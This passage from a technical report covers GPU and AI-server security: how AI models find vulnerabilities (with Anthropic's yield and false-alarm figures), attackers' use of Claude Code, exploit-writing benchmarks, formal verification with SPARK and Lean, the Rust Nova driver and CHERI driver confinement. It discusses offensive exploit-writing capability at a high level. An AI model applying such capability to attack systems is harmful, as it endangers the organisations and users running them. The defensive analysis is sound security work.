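Agents need even more help from people when they audit firmware. One agent reported blank encryption keys in a Bluetooth device as a vulnerability, but captured radio traffic showed that the device never used that part of the code. To test Bluetooth findings, an agent asked the researchers to buy specific monitoring equipment. A model auditing the GSP's firmware would also need this help, because the bugs it reported would need testing on a real NVIDIA GPU, where a memory error may leave no visible sign.

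### Yield, false alarms and cost

The best published figures come from Anthropic, which sells the Claude models it used. In February, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries. By November, Anthropic (2026) had listed far more flaws, of all severities and found by several models.

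| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates proposed by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms, which Anthropic hired, confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. The confirmed findings include bugs that others had already reported and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix. The rate may differ among the 31,590 candidates the firms have not reviewed.

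The model's severity ratings were less reliable at first. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by May reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and had confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. In November, the model and the firms gave the same severity rating to 88% of the 1,868 findings that both had rated, but this comparison includes only findings on Anthropic's disclosure list.

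The gap between 94.2% and the mostly false proposals for Windows drivers probably has several causes. Anthropic used newer models as well as Opus 4.6, and searched open-source code that reviewers could run. Moore's study of management firmware, which also relied on decompiled code, confirmed only about a fifth of its leads.

A reported flaw can be a false alarm even when the attack works in a test. Bajaj and colleagues' agents reported more than 200 flaws in about 25 web applications and tested each on a local copy. A second round of automated checks discarded half of them, and people still found many false alarms among the rest. Some attacks worked only in the test environment. In another case, an agent reported that one user could read another's data, although both were meant to have access.

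Several of Anthropic's published findings concern software that AI services run on. One was in runc, a widely used program that starts containers. Runc followed a link supplied by a container image and could write to the host's files, much as NVIDIA's toolkit mishandled files from images. Another was in Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, and could let a guest access host memory out of bounds. No GPU driver or serving framework appears in the published entries, but Anthropic withholds a finding's details until its disclosure period ends.

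The computing cost is small compared with the price of expert time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic's new Claude Mythos AI model has apparently found thousands of vulnerabilities* quotes Anthropic's figures for a search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old bug. The run that found the bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. These figures exclude the cost of checking findings and fixing bugs. Claude Mythos Preview also found flaws in several video decoders of FFmpeg, the library behind vLLM's video flaw.

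An audit by a language model can go out of date even when the code does not change. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148. If one model finds no vulnerabilities, that is therefore weak evidence that the next will find none. Repeating the search on each release, however, takes little additional preparation.

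### Help for defenders and attackers

NVIDIA was among the companies that received early access to Mythos Preview to check their own software, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. NVIDIA's engineers can use such a model to search the GSP's source code for flaws. Such searches may explain part of the 2026 rise in the company's CVE counts, although its credits do not identify flaws that it found with a model.

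Attackers can use the same tools. SC Media reported that suspected China-sponsored attackers used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, in a campaign against about 30 organisations. *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark, measures how many known vulnerabilities agents can turn into working attacks. It includes 193 cases from the Linux kernel.

The Arizona State team needed more human effort to turn a flaw into an attack than to find it. Their agent, which used Opus 4.6, spent two days trying to get past one of the kernel's defences and succeeded only after an expert stepped in. Anthropic reported that the later Mythos Preview wrote attacks in hours that expert testers said would have taken them weeks. In May, Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it thought no company had strong enough safeguards against misuse, and it expected other companies to develop similar models soon.

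Defenders can search their code before release and fix what they find, but fixing takes longer than searching. By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the findings Anthropic reported. Some had asked the company in May to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. Companies working on their own code moved faster. Anthropic said its customers had used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

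Defenders are therefore likely to gain most where the code's owner can fix it quickly and customers install the update quickly. Attackers gain where either step is slow or never happens, as with a volunteer-run serving framework or a driver branch that no longer receives fixes.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which it produced with the verification company Theorem (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, 2026).

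Formal verification starts with a specification, a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. A proof shows that the program satisfies it in every case covered. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes how Claude turned existing fuzz tests into specifications for 239 entry points, then wrote the proofs. A separate program, Rocq, checked every step, so people did not have to trust Claude's reasoning, but the specification still had to describe the right property.

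A typical specification requires that a test program built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. If the limit is 1,000 bytes, the number of possible inputs has 2,409 digits. A fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of them, but the proof covers them all. It does not cover inputs longer than the limit.

The limit can matter in practice. One flaw that Claude found in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. A correct proof with a limit of 1 MB could still have missed that flaw. Claude found hundreds of bugs during the project, including some that years of testing had missed. It also repaired faulty code and wrote new proofs for the repaired versions.

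The usual comparison is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that people verified largely by hand. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts that work at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. Claude's proofs total 180 million lines, 900 times as many as seL4's, and average nearly 1.5 million lines per library.

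Line counts exaggerate the difference in achievement, because the projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel behaves as a detailed specification requires, while the new proofs are useful mainly because they rule out particular crashes. The new proofs would not have caught Triton's missing ownership check, since Wiz's requests never accessed invalid memory. But the project shows that proofs no longer need years of expert work for each component. Ten months earlier, Kleppmann (2025) had forecast in *Prediction* that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering.

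A proof also depends on everything it assumes to be correct. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, written in the proof language Lean. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which the program relies on but the proof did not cover. Anthropic and Theorem reduced this gap by proving properties of the compiled machine code, so they did not have to assume the compiler was correct. They still had to assume that their models of Linux and the processor were accurate.

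Their proofs cover single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors. An AI server usually runs the same libraries on x86 or Arm processors, often in multithreaded programs. Even a different compiler setting produces different machine code, so someone would have to prove the property again for the file on the server.

Although the method works on compiled code, it would be hard to apply to closed software such as cuDNN or the GSP's firmware. Claude derived its specifications from public fuzz tests, and closed firmware has none. An outsider would have to infer what the firmware should do before proving anything, and could not repair the code after finding a flaw. For a new release of an open library, the developers need a new proof or a check that the old one still applies. Anthropic expects that reusing earlier proofs will reduce this work.

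### SPARK in NVIDIA's firmware

NVIDIA began investigating SPARK for its most sensitive firmware in 2018, according to *Exterminating Buffer Overflows and Other Embarrassing Vulnerabilities with SPARK Ada on Tegra* (Ochem, 2020). SPARK is a restricted form of the Ada programming language, designed so that tools can prove properties of the code. Programmers write contracts, which state what must be true before a function runs and what will be true afterwards, and the tools try to prove that every call respects them.

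Such a check could have prevented the GPUBreach overflow, in which NVIDIA's kernel driver trusted the length given in a message. In SPARK, the copying function would have a contract limiting that length to the size of the buffer. The tools could not prove the call safe until the programmer added a length check, so the programmer would find the error before running the code. The driver is mostly written in C, though NVIDIA uses SPARK elsewhere.

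According to AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025), NVIDIA engineers use SPARK to prove that selected firmware modules contain no run-time errors, such as numeric overflows and out-of-range memory accesses. The modules run on small RISC-V control processors. Each NVIDIA chip set has 10 to 40 of these processors, and the company had shipped more than a billion by 2024. AdaCore's *NVIDIA Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era* adds that NVIDIA proves that its root-of-trust code conforms to its specification, which is a stronger result.

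SPARK code can call functions written in C or assembly, so NVIDIA can convert its firmware a piece at a time. The proofs don't cover those functions. The tools can show that the SPARK code passes valid values, but NVIDIA's engineers have to test whether the C function returns what its contract specifies. A memory error inside the C function could also corrupt the proven code's data.

AdaCore also worked with NVIDIA on a SPARK library for SPDM, the standard message format that devices use for attestation. Using SPARK here is sensible because the library must read messages from an untrusted party. Supermicro's controllers, for example, had buffer overflows in code that read unverified files.

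These accounts come from AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools. They do not list every verified module, so a customer cannot tell whether the GSP's main program has been verified. Security NEXT reported that NVIDIA's September 2026 bulletin still included firmware flaws, so the proofs do not cover all of NVIDIA's firmware.

NVIDIA can rerun the proof tools on each new build, which makes SPARK's results easier to maintain than those of a manual review. But the source is closed, so customers have to trust the results.

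### Nova, a driver written in Rust

Linux developers are writing Nova, an open driver for recent NVIDIA GPUs, in Rust. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could use memory after freeing it, and the compiled program checks array positions as it runs. The two out-of-bounds writes that Moneta found in NVIDIA's driver came from a miscalculated buffer size. In ordinary Rust code, the same miscalculation would cause a crash when the driver tried to write past the end of the buffer, rather than letting it overwrite other data. A crash can still interrupt every customer on a shared machine.

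Drivers cannot follow these rules everywhere, because they have to read device registers and memory that the GPU can change, and Rust allows this only in blocks marked "unsafe". These marks give auditors a shorter list of places to examine, including those where the driver reads the GSP's messages. The compiler repeats its checks on each build, but reviewers must look again at any unsafe block that changes.

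Rust also does not prevent mistakes in a program's logic. Bajaj and colleagues examined 24 widely used C libraries that AI agents had rewritten in Rust. The agents had information about earlier flaws and instructions to avoid them, but a single pass by another agent still found, on average, several old mistakes per library. People who rewrite software by hand often repeat old mistakes too. Nova's developers would benefit from testing it against flaws that NVIDIA has already fixed in its own driver, where public records are detailed enough.

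Nova replaces NVIDIA's kernel driver but keeps the GSP's closed firmware, so auditors can inspect no more of the GSP than they can with NVIDIA's open driver. They can read about start-up in the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, which describes the FSP's role in starting Hopper and Blackwell GPUs and how the sequence differs from Ampere's. NVIDIA can change the format of the driver's requests to the GSP in a new firmware release, and Nova's developers must then adapt the driver.

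### Moving the driver out of the kernel

At the CCS security conference in 2025, Metzger, Markettos and colleagues presented *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments*, in which they moved a driver for Arm's Mali GPUs out of the kernel and into an ordinary process. An attacker who takes over that process still has to find a way into the kernel. The design addresses both accidental flaws and malicious code inserted into the driver before its release.

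The driver process is not allowed to control the GPU's page tables, because it could use them to reach any part of the machine's memory. The researchers moved control of them into a small kernel component, which creates entries only for memory set aside for GPU buffers. The kernel also responds first to GPU interrupts, running the driver's code for this in a tightly restricted interpreter.

Windows once ran its graphics drivers outside the kernel, but Microsoft moved them inside in the 1990s to improve performance. Each message between an application and a separate driver process takes time, partly because the processor must switch between their memory maps. The researchers' second version reduces this delay with CHERI, an extension to the processor's design.

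On a CHERI processor, a pointer includes the limits of the memory it may access and the operations it permits. The hardware blocks any access outside those limits, and a program can narrow a pointer's rights but never widen them. The driver and the applications can therefore share one memory map, and each can use only the memory its pointers allow. An application can pass the driver a pointer to a message instead of copying it.

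The slowdowns below are relative to the original driver in the kernel.

| Type of program | Driver in an ordinary process: average (maximum) | Driver in a CHERI compartment: average (maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| General computing | 7.9% (48.2%) | 6% (36.6%) |
| Graphics | 5.5% (12.6%) | 5% (11.2%) |

The slowdown was greatest for programs that started many short GPU tasks and waited for each to finish, and below 2% for several programs that spent most of their time calculating. CUDA normally starts work through the GPU's doorbell without entering the kernel driver, so moving NVIDIA's driver might slow inference less than these figures suggest. Nobody has measured this, and the tests used one processor core and a mobile GPU.

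Metzger and colleagues used Morello, an experimental Arm processor and the only CHERI system with a GPU at the time. The CHERI version needs further work because the operating system they used could not yet withdraw pointers to freed memory, and full protection against attacks on the processor's branch prediction would need a new hardware register. The version that uses an ordinary process could run on existing processors.

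For this small driver, the change increased the amount of privileged code from 3,209 lines to 4,511, counting the new kernel framework, interpreter and page-table component. However, several drivers could share most of the new code, and the open NVIDIA driver that Moneta tested is nearly 300 times as long as this one, so the potential reduction there is much larger.

Confinement suits closed code and frequent releases better than the other methods do. The GPU maker could supply its driver as a compiled file, and the operating system's developers would need to review only the page-table component and the interfaces around it. A new release would run inside the same limits even if it had new flaws. Someone with the source would first have to separate the driver from its page-table code, which would be a large job for NVIDIA's driver.

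The design protects the host better than it protects data on the GPU. One driver process manages GPU buffers for many applications, so an attacker who controlled it could probably still interfere with other users' work, including the weights and conversations on a model server.
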